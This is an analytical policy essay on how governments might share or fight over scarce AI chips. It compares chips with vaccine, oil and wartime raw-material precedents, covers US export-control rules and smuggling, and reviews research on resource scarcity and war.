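In a 2022 modeling study, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that about 600,000 more people would have survived 2021 if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of the year. Another 2022 modeling study, by Sam Moore and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, put the figure at about 1.3 million if countries had shared doses according to need rather than wealth. The two estimates don't conflict, because they compare 2021 with different alternatives. Both probably overstate how many lives more deliveries alone could have saved, because some health services would have struggled to use the doses in time.

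### Did dependence on each other's inputs hold governments back?

No major vaccine producer announced an outright ban on vaccine exports, although dozens of governments had restricted mask exports a year earlier. Evenett and colleagues suggest that producers held back because cutting off another producer risked losing ingredients they needed. The 13 producers they identified, counting the EU as one, bought 88 percent of their key vaccine ingredients from one another in the years before the pandemic, compared with 68 percent for goods of all kinds.

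The best example of how dependence on another country's supplies can discourage export bans is the EU's dispute with Britain over AstraZeneca's missing doses. The EU threatened to stop vaccine exports to Britain in early 2021 but never did. Pfizer's vaccine requires fats called lipids, and British exports of such materials to Belgium and Germany were rising at the time. Bown and Bollyky think this dependence may have contributed to the EU's restraint. Italy did block a shipment to Australia, which also fits this explanation because Australia made vaccine but had not been a major source of ingredients for the EU. But one blocked shipment is weak evidence, and the EU had other reasons for restraint, including its companies' wish to be seen as reliable.

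Mutual dependence is a limited safeguard. It doesn't protect countries that supply nothing, which is most of them. It also didn't stop France and Germany from withholding masks from Italy, whose economy is about as closely tied to theirs as any in the world.

Evenett and colleagues also worry about hidden restrictions. A government can see that a delivery is late but often can't tell whether a machine broke down or a foreign official intervened. If the shortfall is bad enough, it may assume the delay was deliberate and retaliate. The same could easily happen with chips. If a manufacturing problem reduced South Korean memory deliveries to American companies while Seoul was known to be favoring other customers, Washington might wrongly blame Seoul and retaliate against an ally.

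Bown and Bollyky proposed an agreement in which the main producers would promise not to restrict exports and would ration scarce inputs openly. Other countries could also pay to expand a supplier's capacity in return for some of the output. No such agreement emerged during the pandemic.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

Few companies make vaccines, and even fewer make advanced chips. Bown and Bollyky compare the contract manufacturers that made many of the COVID-19 vaccines to those in the semiconductor industry. But a vaccine company could choose among dozens of such firms, while most designers of advanced chips depend on TSMC. Both products take months to make, and new plants must meet exacting standards before they produce anything usable.

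Advance purchase is already normal in the chip market, though mostly by companies rather than governments. If output fell, American technology companies could have a contractual claim on most of the remaining chips without any government having acted. Washington could make this worse for buyers elsewhere by issuing priority orders that required an American memory maker such as Micron to serve American buyers first. A foreign government short of chips might not care whether contracts or priority orders were responsible.

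In a chip shortage, political pressure would probably come mainly from AI companies, their large customers and the military. A lack of compute is much less visible to voters than the vaccine shortage was in 2021, when they were watching people die and could see how many doses other countries had. The groups pressing for chips would be smaller, but they have good access to ministers.

A more important difference is that governments had a selfish reason to share vaccines, whereas they have one to keep chips from rivals. Vaccinating a neighboring country slows the virus and makes dangerous new variants less likely. Compute may help a rival build weapons or overtake other countries in AI. Even with a selfish reason to share vaccines, rich governments took most of the early doses. If they were this reluctant to share something that would have protected them, they are unlikely to share chips with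 a rival during a shortage. An ally's compute is less worrying, so cooperation between allies seems more plausible.

Demand for vaccine also has a limit, because extra doses are worth little at home once most willing adults have had theirs. In July 2021 the United States bought 500 million Pfizer doses to donate through COVAX, and that November it let the African Union take its place in Moderna's queue. A state competing for a lead in AI has no point at which it has enough chips. It would probably give up old chips first, much as the first doses the United States lent were of a vaccine that Americans weren't using.

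Supply also grew far faster than it could for chips. Vaccine makers had projected 800 million doses by the end of 2020 but delivered only 20 million to 30 million. In 2021, according to Bown, European plants made more than 2.5 billion, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants 1 billion. The American contracts had helped to spread production, because companies that expected the US government to keep the output of their American plants built others abroad. The worst of the competition was over in about a year. Chip companies would have the same incentive to build elsewhere, but new fabs take years, so chip restrictions would have to last much longer before new supply made them unnecessary. Many mask restrictions outlasted a shortage of a few months, so some chip restrictions might become permanent.

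Compute is easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because its owner can rent it out. A government can't get back a dose it gives away, so every donation is a risk while its own people are waiting. With compute, it could let a foreign hospital or university use a cluster for a month, or only at night, and then take it back. This makes sharing less risky for the lender but gives the borrower much less security, as Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips abroad found in November 2026.

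## Sharing scarce chips among allies through tiers and quotas

The United States has more control than any other country over which allies get scarce AI chips. It claims the right to require a license for nearly every advanced chip sold anywhere, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology. In January 2025, it published its first worldwide ranking of buyers to keep chips away from China, but the episode also shows how allies react when Washington ranks them.

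### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country and treated three groups of countries differently.

The top group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. Companies based there could buy chips without a license if they promised, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model. The Bureau picked countries that guarded against diversion (the rerouting of chips to a forbidden buyer) and whose companies would probably use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The bottom group was the countries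 under an American arms embargo, notably China, with 25 destinations by the law firm Steptoe's count. The Bureau kept its strict existing controls on them. Every other country fell in the middle, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil.

The Bureau would normally approve licenses for a middle-group country until it reached a cap, and refuse them after that. The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for the three years from 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. So the cap was

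*790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s*

A country buying newer chips would have reached the cap with fewer of them. It could have bought only about 22,000 B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. The cap was also the same for every country, so it allowed one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. Washington could double the cap for a government that gave it security assurances.

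Some purchases didn't count toward the cap. Any buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Companies that passed a security review could have far more. A local one could hold the equivalent of 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau set these limits about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

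Cloud companies from the top group could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. They could place up to 25 percent of their computing power outside the top group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's whole cap. The rule strongly favored American-owned data centers in the middle group over independent buyers there.

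### Complaints and withdrawal

The middle group included 17 of the EU's 27 members, according to the Science Business article *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Two senior EU officials replied in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Three NATO members warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They had a practical point, since goods normally cross from Germany into Poland without a customs check.

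The companies that sell chips and computing abroad objected too. Oracle (2025) pointed out that a leaked draft had listed 20 favored countries, and asked what Switzerland and Poland had done to be dropped from the list in the two weeks before the final version. It also complained that the rule treated Israel like Yemen. The National (2025) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the rule's security aim but objected to putting so many countries in the second tier. Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach". In April, seven Republican senators argued that the rule would lead buyers to turn to cheap Chinese substitutes (Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

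The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), officials were told not to enforce it, and the department promised a replacement. The cap never stopped a sale, so nobody knows whether the senators were right.

### Deals instead of tiers

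That same week President Trump toured the Gulf and began making separate deals. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reportedly reached a preliminary agreement to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Even at the B200's score, each approval comes to about 1.26 billion TPP, over one and a half times the old cap per country. Governments with money, electricity and access to the president could now get more chips than the rule would have allowed, while other governments had no published quota to cite.

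Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, groups of companies put together packages of chips, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government would support the packages it chose with loans and diplomacy. The program can win customers only if the companies have chips to sell.

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a club. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centers. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) describes new initiatives in June 2026 to enlarge it. In November the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration, which is about stopping the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the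 partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Five of the nine were in the middle group in 2025. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, though the supply chain depends on both.

Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* presents the declaration as a response to Chinese competition. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its members have agreed to protect the technology together, but agreeing on who goes without it is much harder.

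### The rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule, the promised replacement, formally removed most of the diffusion rule and put a much shorter list of countries in its place. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. So an exporter can still sell chips to Amazon for a data center in Malaysia without a license, but needs one to sell them to a Malaysian company.

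The other main part of the new rule covers renting. The Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent it in Johor. Under the new rule, anyone who ships or transfers chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That threshold equals only about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license.

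The Bureau's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The Bureau chose the five countries because the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It gave no separate reason for Brazil. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) identifies the most likely reason as a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a large data center.

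### How much smuggling is there?

Many restricted chips have probably reached China, though the public evidence is indirect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. If they were all H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with servers and cooling, that would be roughly 1.1 million chips. This is within Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, but well above its median of 660,000.

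Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan were worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China.

Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, can take the same route, so the gap alone proves little. The prices are stronger evidence, because the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. The analysts put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that is about 220,000 chips. The estimate excludes anything hidden from customs and chips that went through the United States,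 which the analysts believe is the largest route.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found server racks with no GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

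### How the listed countries reacted

None of the four Southeast Asian governments retaliated in the first days. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and began assessing the effects on its businesses (AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026)). Its position was odd because news that it had signed the San Francisco Declaration came out on the same day as the rule. According to Ang, Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centers, Indonesia asked its industry for comments, and Malaysia was already checking whether chips had been re-exported.

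The companies went further than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to all four countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data center industry as booming until then. Evidently, a license requirement can cut off a country's supply before officials have refused any licenses.

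### A ceiling is not a ration

The diffusion rule capped how many chips Poland could buy but did not guarantee it any. If the rule were in force and chip output halved, Poland would still be allowed to buy up to 50,000 H100s, but it might not find a seller. The November rule doesn't guarantee supply either, since a Thai company with a license still has to wait in line with other buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 regulation on H200 sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), includes a scarcity test that covers only American buyers. A sale to China could still go ahead if a German hospital were waiting for the same chips.

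Allied governments have twice built systems to share shortages rather than just to keep goods from an enemy.

### The Combined Boards

In January 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill set up joint American and British boards for munitions, shipping and raw materials. Boards for food and production followed in June. The Combined Raw Materials Board compared what the two countries needed with what the Allies could get, then recommended how to divide the supply. It also split up the buying to keep the two governments from bidding against each other for materials such as tin. The Americans, for example, bought in Latin America and the British in much of their empire.

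The board could only make recommendations, but they usually took effect because its American member was also a senior official of the War Production Board, which controlled the metal. The joint production board did much worse. It was supposed to merge the two countries' production plans, but neither military would let it.

The boards could measure need because the two countries had a common war plan. If the plan called for an invasion, landing craft got priority. The United States and its allies have no such plan for AI, so it is hard to say whether a Japanese robotics company needs a cluster more than a French laboratory does.

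The boards also ranked allies. Canada got seats on two of them, the Soviet Union negotiated its supplies separately, and China asked for a seat on the munitions board but didn't get one. Chinese leaders resented this but had little choice except to stay in the alliance, because Japanese troops occupied much of their country.

### Sharing oil

During the embargo of 1973–74, Arab producers cut off oil to the Netherlands, and several of its European partners were reluctant to share theirs openly because they feared being cut off too. The oil companies quietly rerouted oil from elsewhere to Dutch ports. In November 1974, sixteen countries signed an agreement to share oil officially in future, through a new International Energy Agency (IEA).

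The system starts when the group loses 7 percent of its normal oil supply. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent. If that isn't enough, members cover the rest of the shortfall from their emergency stocks, in proportion to the stocks they are required to hold. A member that still has more oil than its share must pass some on to other members.

Suppose three countries import all their oil and normally use 50, 30 and 20 barrels. An embargo on the third country halves its supply, so the group has 90 barrels instead of 100.

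| Country | Normal use | Supply after embargo | Consumption allowed (−7%) | From stocks | Share of supply | Gives or receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 45 | Gives 5 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 27.9 | 0.9 | 27 | Gives 3 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 18 | Receives 8 |

Each country ends up with 90 percent of its normal supply, so the embargo on C has failed. If one member alone loses more than 7 percent, it bears the first 7 percent of the loss itself and the others share the rest. Once the agency's staff find that supply has fallen far enough, sharing begins unless governments vote to stop it.

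The members never put the full oil-sharing system into effect in the half century before the 2026 war in Iran, though it is excellent on paper. In 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the group's shortfall stayed under 7 percent. Sweden said its own losses were larger and asked for help under the agreement, but the members did not activate the sharing system. Governments and companies outbid each other for spare cargoes, and the price of oil more than doubled. When Iraq invaded Iran the next year, the members informally pressed companies to use their stocks and stay out of the spot market. This worked better, partly because stocks were high.

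From 1984, members could release stocks together under a simpler procedure, without waiting for a 7 percent loss. They did so in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. In March 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz largely closed, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever, again putting more oil on the market rather than dividing what was left.

The oil precedent is discouraging for chip sharing. Governments have preferred to sell oil from storage because it spares them from taking oil from each other, but there is no equivalent store of computing. The nearest substitute would be to lend an ally time on existing clusters. Otherwise, a chip-sharing agreement would have to start by taking chips from some members to supply others, the step that oil importers avoided.

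### What a chip ration would need

For oil, the trigger for sharing is a 7 percent fall in supply from the previous year's level. AI chip output grows so fast that the same trigger would come far too late. If deliveries in 2027 were 7 percent below JPMorgan's figure for 2026, buyers would already be missing 35 percent of the chips the bank had forecast for 2027. It would make more sense to measure the loss against signed contracts, with a discount for duplicate orders.

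Quotas could be based on past purchases, which are easy to check, but this would give the United States about three-quarters of the chips and leave latecomers with almost none. Asking governments what they need invites exaggeration, as American metal planners found in 1943. A compromise would be to set aside a small amount for essential uses, such as hospitals and defense, and divide the rest in proportion to past purchases.

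Suppose the United States normally buys 70 units of new compute, its closest allies 20 and lower-ranked partners 10, but only 50 units are available in total. A formula that splits supply in proportion to normal purchases gives them 35, 10 and 5. Now suppose the group first sets aside 10 units for essential uses, with 3 going to the United States, 2 to the close allies and 5 to the partners, and then splits the other 40 in proportion. The totals become 31, 10 and 9. The partners get nearly their normal supply, and the United States gets 4 fewer units than under the proportional split.

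A country that hid chips or let them leak to China could be penalized by losing part of its next delivery, and the anti-diversion checks that Washington already demands would help to catch it. The United States would be harder to penalize because it could keep all the chips its companies own. Only the few allies that make lithography machines or memory could respond by withholding them. Without some penalty on the United States, an agreement would mostly formalize its ability to get chips first.

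### Would low-ranked allies turn to China?

Allies with a low ranking probably won't turn to China for chips soon. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged that Huawei couldn't fill the gap left by Nvidia in the short term, although it expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their ranking "bitterly". Beijing would be very reluctant to export many chips while Chinese buyers were queuing for them. If it did export a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output, the rest of the world would get less than 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's output provided, so Washington could offer allies more with a very small quota.

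The danger is greater if TSMC stops production altogether. Huawei might then be one of the few companies still making AI chips, and offering even a few thousand chips could win China a lot of goodwill from a government that the United States had left without any. But China would badly want those chips itself, so I expect such offers would be rare and would go to countries that could give something specific in return, such as access to a port or a mineral.

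Lower-ranked states can move away from Washington in other ways, such as using Chinese models, many of which are free to download and can run on older chips, or putting less effort into export checks. Washington depends on Malaysian customs officers and Indonesian police to find out where servers went, and the Malaysian and Indonesian governments gain little from that work if their own companies can't get chips.

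Allies may also grow uneasy about depending on American-owned data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a country without its own compute could lose access in a crisis, perhaps because the provider's government redirects scarce capacity to other priorities. They argue for a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States can't build all the world's AI infrastructure alone. Both American rules, however, encourage countries outside the top rank to depend on American companies, because chips are easiest to install there when an American company owns them.

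Countries would be more likely to accept a ranking if they could see why they were placed where they were and how to move up. The diffusion rule offered some of this by doubling the cap for governments that gave assurances, but nobody explained to Poland why it was placed where it was. The separate deals that followed are more flexible but even harder to predict. In a shortage, a modest guaranteed minimum for every partner that keeps its chips out of China would probably strengthen the coalition more than a finer set of tiers, and by the arithmetic above it would take fairly few chips. Washington would have to promise the minimum before the shortage, while the 4 units still seemed like a small amount.

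## Whether scarcity of resources leads states to war

An ally that gets too few chips can complain or put less effort into catching smugglers, but a rival that has lost its supply altogether might consider using force. Many people assume that shortages often lead states to war, and *Resource Wars* (Klare, 2001) made one of the best-known cases for this view. Michael Klare, a defense analyst, expected growing populations, rising consumption and the spread of industry to strain limited supplies of oil, water and minerals. He thought markets, new technology and cooperation would settle some of the competition, but feared some of it would turn violent.

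Klare thought that once governments declare a resource vital to national security, they see it as worth fighting for. This worried him more than scarcity itself. In 1980, for example, President Carter said that the United States would use any means necessary, including military force, to keep oil flowing from the Persian Gulf. American and Chinese officials already describe AI chips in similar terms. If Klare is right, we would expect states to have fought often over water, which nobody can live without, and over oil, which every modern army needs.

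### Water

Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, in *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, compiled reported events between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. They scored each event from −7, a formal declaration of war over water, to +7, two countries voluntarily uniting over it. Of the 1,831 events, 67 percent were cooperative, including 157 treaties, and 28 percent involved conflict. Extensive military action occurred in 21 cases, nearly all about the quantity of water, but no country declared war over water.

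About half the events came from electronic news databases, which cover recent decades better, so the totals can't show whether conflict was increasing. The data also lean toward the Middle East and North Africa, the least cooperative region, which makes the overall result more convincing. But the researchers left out attacks on dams, border disputes along rivers and fights within a single country, so their data show how governments deal with sharing a river but are little help in judging how often water makes a war worse.

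Scarcity was a poor predictor of conflict. Neither a dry climate nor heavy dependence on river water explained much. The most promising predictor was a sudden change, such as a large new dam or a new border across a river basin, with no treaty or joint commission to help the countries adjust. More recently, *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation over the World's International Freshwater Resources* (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023) found that countries still mostly cooperate but that conflicts have increased slightly since 2000, largely over water quantity and dams that one country builds alone.

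The loss of TSMC's fabs would be a sudden change of this kind, and there is no treaty on how to share the remaining chips. Countries on the same river also have to keep dealing with each other, so they have a reason to compromise that chip buyers on different continents may lack.

### Oil

The two leading studies of oil and war seem to contradict each other. Colgan (2013), in *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests*, calls oil a leading cause of war and links it to between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over places with known or suspected oil or gas, and found none in which a country started a major war mainly to get the oil.

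The studies measure different things. Colgan looks for any of eight links between oil and war, including oil money that lets an aggressive leader ignore opposition at home, and clashes over shipping routes. Seizing oil is only one of them, and Colgan agrees that people often exaggerate its role. Even where there is a link, the war might have happened without oil.

Meierding asks only whether countries fought to get oil. She found about 20 brief, mostly nonfatal "oil spats" and a few "oil campaigns" within wars that began for other reasons. The one "oil gambit" was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which she attributes mainly to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States was trying to overthrow him. Her definition is strict, and a list of conflicts leaves out cases where leaders considered seizing oil and decided against it. For example, Fettweis (2009) reports that Washington drew up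 plans to seize Arab oil by force during the 1973 embargo, but no war followed.

Meierding's explanation is that the drawbacks of seizing oil outweigh the gains. An invasion can wreck the wells, local people resist the occupiers, other countries retaliate, and oil companies won't invest where they don't know who will be in charge. The American raid on Venezuela in January 2026 tested this argument. After US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, President Trump said the United States would "take back the oil". *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* (Meierding 2026) notes that the raid did not damage the oil industry and left behind no troops for local people to attack. But restoring Venezuela's former output would cost an estimated $100 billion over a decade, and American oil companies were wary. Meierding suspects that the raid was an outlier because it served several other goals.

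*A New U.S.-Venezuelan Oil Partnership* (Ziemer and Johnston, 2026) reports that by late August the two governments had completed what Trump called the biggest oil deal in history. The raid weakens the claim that states no longer use force for oil, but it does not support the claim that shortages make them do so, because oil was cheap at the time.

Oil is more often a weapon in a conflict than the reason for it, according to Dag Harald Claes, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, in the forskning.no article *Olje er sjelden årsaken til krig* (2026). The article's examples include Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz. American chip controls also use a scarce good to pressure a rival.

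### The statistical record

In *Do natural resources matter for interstate and intrastate armed conflict?*, Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on wars within and between countries. They found rather weak support for the idea that scarcity causes conflict, and somewhat more support for abundance as a cause. They called for better data on minor clashes and local shortages, and for more attention to reverse causation, since war can also cause shortages. A later meta-analysis, *Natural Resources and Conflict*, reports a robust link between resources and conflict but finds that results depend on the methods researchers use.

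In *Interstate resource conflicts*, Bareis (2024) studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2010 and found that states that depended on imported resources started fewer military disputes when they had a wide range of suppliers. These disputes include threats and shows of force, and very few became wars. This is a bad sign for chips, because nearly all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so buyers can't spread their orders over many countries.

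### Why expectations matter

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that dependence on trade can lead to peace or war depending on what leaders expect. A state that needs foreign oil and expects to keep getting it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. If it expects them to cut it off, it may decide to fight while it still has fuel. His theory of trade expectations weighs the gains from trade against the losses from a cut-off:

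*expected value of trade = (chance it continues × gain) − (chance of a cut-off × loss)*

Suppose trade is worth 100 to a country, and a cut-off would cost it 100 because its factories rely on imports. If its leaders think trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing, the expected value is 90 − 10 = 80. If they think the chance is 30 percent, the expected value is 30 − 70 = −40, and waiting looks much worse, even though the country is just as dependent on trade.

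Copeland tests the theory on great-power crises since 1790, using leaders' records. These are the right cases for studying a rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but there are few of them. The records may also be unreliable, because leaders who have already decided on war have reason to exaggerate how bad the alternative looked.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a government might expect to be cut off. Global networks often run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can use it to spy on others or shut them out. In 2012, for example, the banking network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure. The most likely response is to build a way around the hub, as China is trying to do with chips. But each cut-off also gives other countries reason to expect another, and Copeland considers that expectation dangerous.

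### Japan, 1940–41

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1940 Congress gave President Roosevelt power to restrict exports, and he stopped sales of aviation fuel rated 87 octane or higher. Japan bought 86-octane fuel instead. That September, as Japanese troops moved into northern Indochina, Roosevelt also banned exports of scrap iron and steel.

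Japan tried to buy more oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but the talks failed on June 17, 1941. On July 2, Japan's leaders met in Tokyo with Emperor Hirohito present and concluded that Japan needed the Indies' oil to continue its war in China, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Takshashila's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) quotes the historian David Van Reybrouck's account of these events. Japanese troops then entered southern Indochina, and Roosevelt responded in late July by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. Japan then couldn't get permission to pay for oil, so the freeze became a complete embargo.

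Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor on July 31 that the country's oil would last two years, or 18 months if it went to war. On November 5 the head of the government's Planning Board presented a forecast for a war in which Japan captured the Indies. The figures below are in millions of kiloliters and come from the conference records that Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The opening stock leaves out 1.5 million kiloliters that planners wanted to keep as a minimum reserve.

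| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable stock at the start | 6.9 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| Made at home, including synthetic oil | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| From the Indies | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Consumption | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Left at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

By the same figures, Japan's usable oil would have run out about 18 months into the war without supplies from the Indies. Even with those supplies, the planners expected stocks to fall to 150,000 kiloliters, or about 11 days' use. This forecast was too hopeful, because Japan used more oil than planned and American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying oil to Japan.

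Japan and the United States were still negotiating in November. Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, and Washington considered a three-month truce that would allow limited sales to Japan. It dropped the idea and on November 26 asked Japan to withdraw from China and all of Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and British Malaya less than two weeks later.

Historians disagree about how much oil drove Japan's decision to go to war. Walker's *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance* (2024) treats the Pacific War as a resource war for energy independence. Meierding calls the invasion of the Indies an oil campaign within the war in China, and argues that Japan wouldn't have fought for oil without that war. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* puts more weight on leaders who doubted that they could win but wouldn't take responsibility for backing down. Jonathan Utley argues that officials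 made the embargo tighter than Roosevelt had intended, while Waldo Heinrichs sees it as a deliberate attempt to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

Meierding is probably right about the origins of the conflict, since Japan wanted the Indies before the full oil embargo and needed so much oil because of its war in China. But Japan had fought in China for four years without attacking the United States. The embargo gave its leaders a deadline, which explains much of why they attacked in 1941.

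### The commitment problem

Both sides lose lives and wealth in a war, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes can't is that states bluff about their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more.

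Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and the winner of a war would get all of it. A would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. A can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from war, and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Any deal that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both than war.

Now suppose B is about to grow stronger, and A's chance of winning will soon fall to 40 percent. B will then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, so it will accept no deal that leaves A more than 50. B can promise A 60 today, but both know B will break the promise. A does better by attacking now, even though both would prefer a lasting deal.

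If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 55 percent, B would later expect 35 from war and could leave A as much as 65. A could then afford to wait. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general condition, which in its simplest form is that war can follow when

*the coming shift in power > the total cost of fighting*

In the first case the shift is 30 and the total cost is 20, while in the second the shift is only 15. This version assumes the shift comes too quickly for B to compensate A beforehand.

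Japan was losing its oil supply, and its leaders expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944 because the United States was building so many ships. Washington could have promised oil in return for a withdrawal from China, but nothing would have stopped it from cutting off the oil again once its new fleet was ready.

The same reasoning suggests that a worldwide halt in chip production is less dangerous than a cut-off aimed at one state. A worldwide halt roughly freezes each side's share of compute, so it causes little shift in power by itself, whereas a state that is cut off alone quickly falls behind. A worldwide halt may be most dangerous near its end, if one side expects its rival's fabs to reopen first.

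Nobody knows how much a larger share of compute would change the outcome of a war. If it would change the odds of winning by only a few percentage points, the losses from fighting a nuclear power would be much too great for Powell's condition to apply. If leaders believed that the first state to build some very advanced AI would dominate the others, they might expect a shift in power large enough to justify almost any losses. Exaggerated claims about AI could therefore make war more likely.

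### Would seizing a fab pay?

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) argues that a ruthless conqueror can profit from an advanced economy. Nazi Germany extracted roughly a third of France's national output in a typical year of the occupation, and the Škoda works in Czechoslovakia made weapons for the German army. People in occupied countries kept working because they needed wages and because the police could find anyone who organized resistance.

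Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering a modern industrial economy brings less economic gain than it once did. Companies now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror captures only one part of the chain. Foreign firms can stop supplying the rest, and skilled workers may leave.

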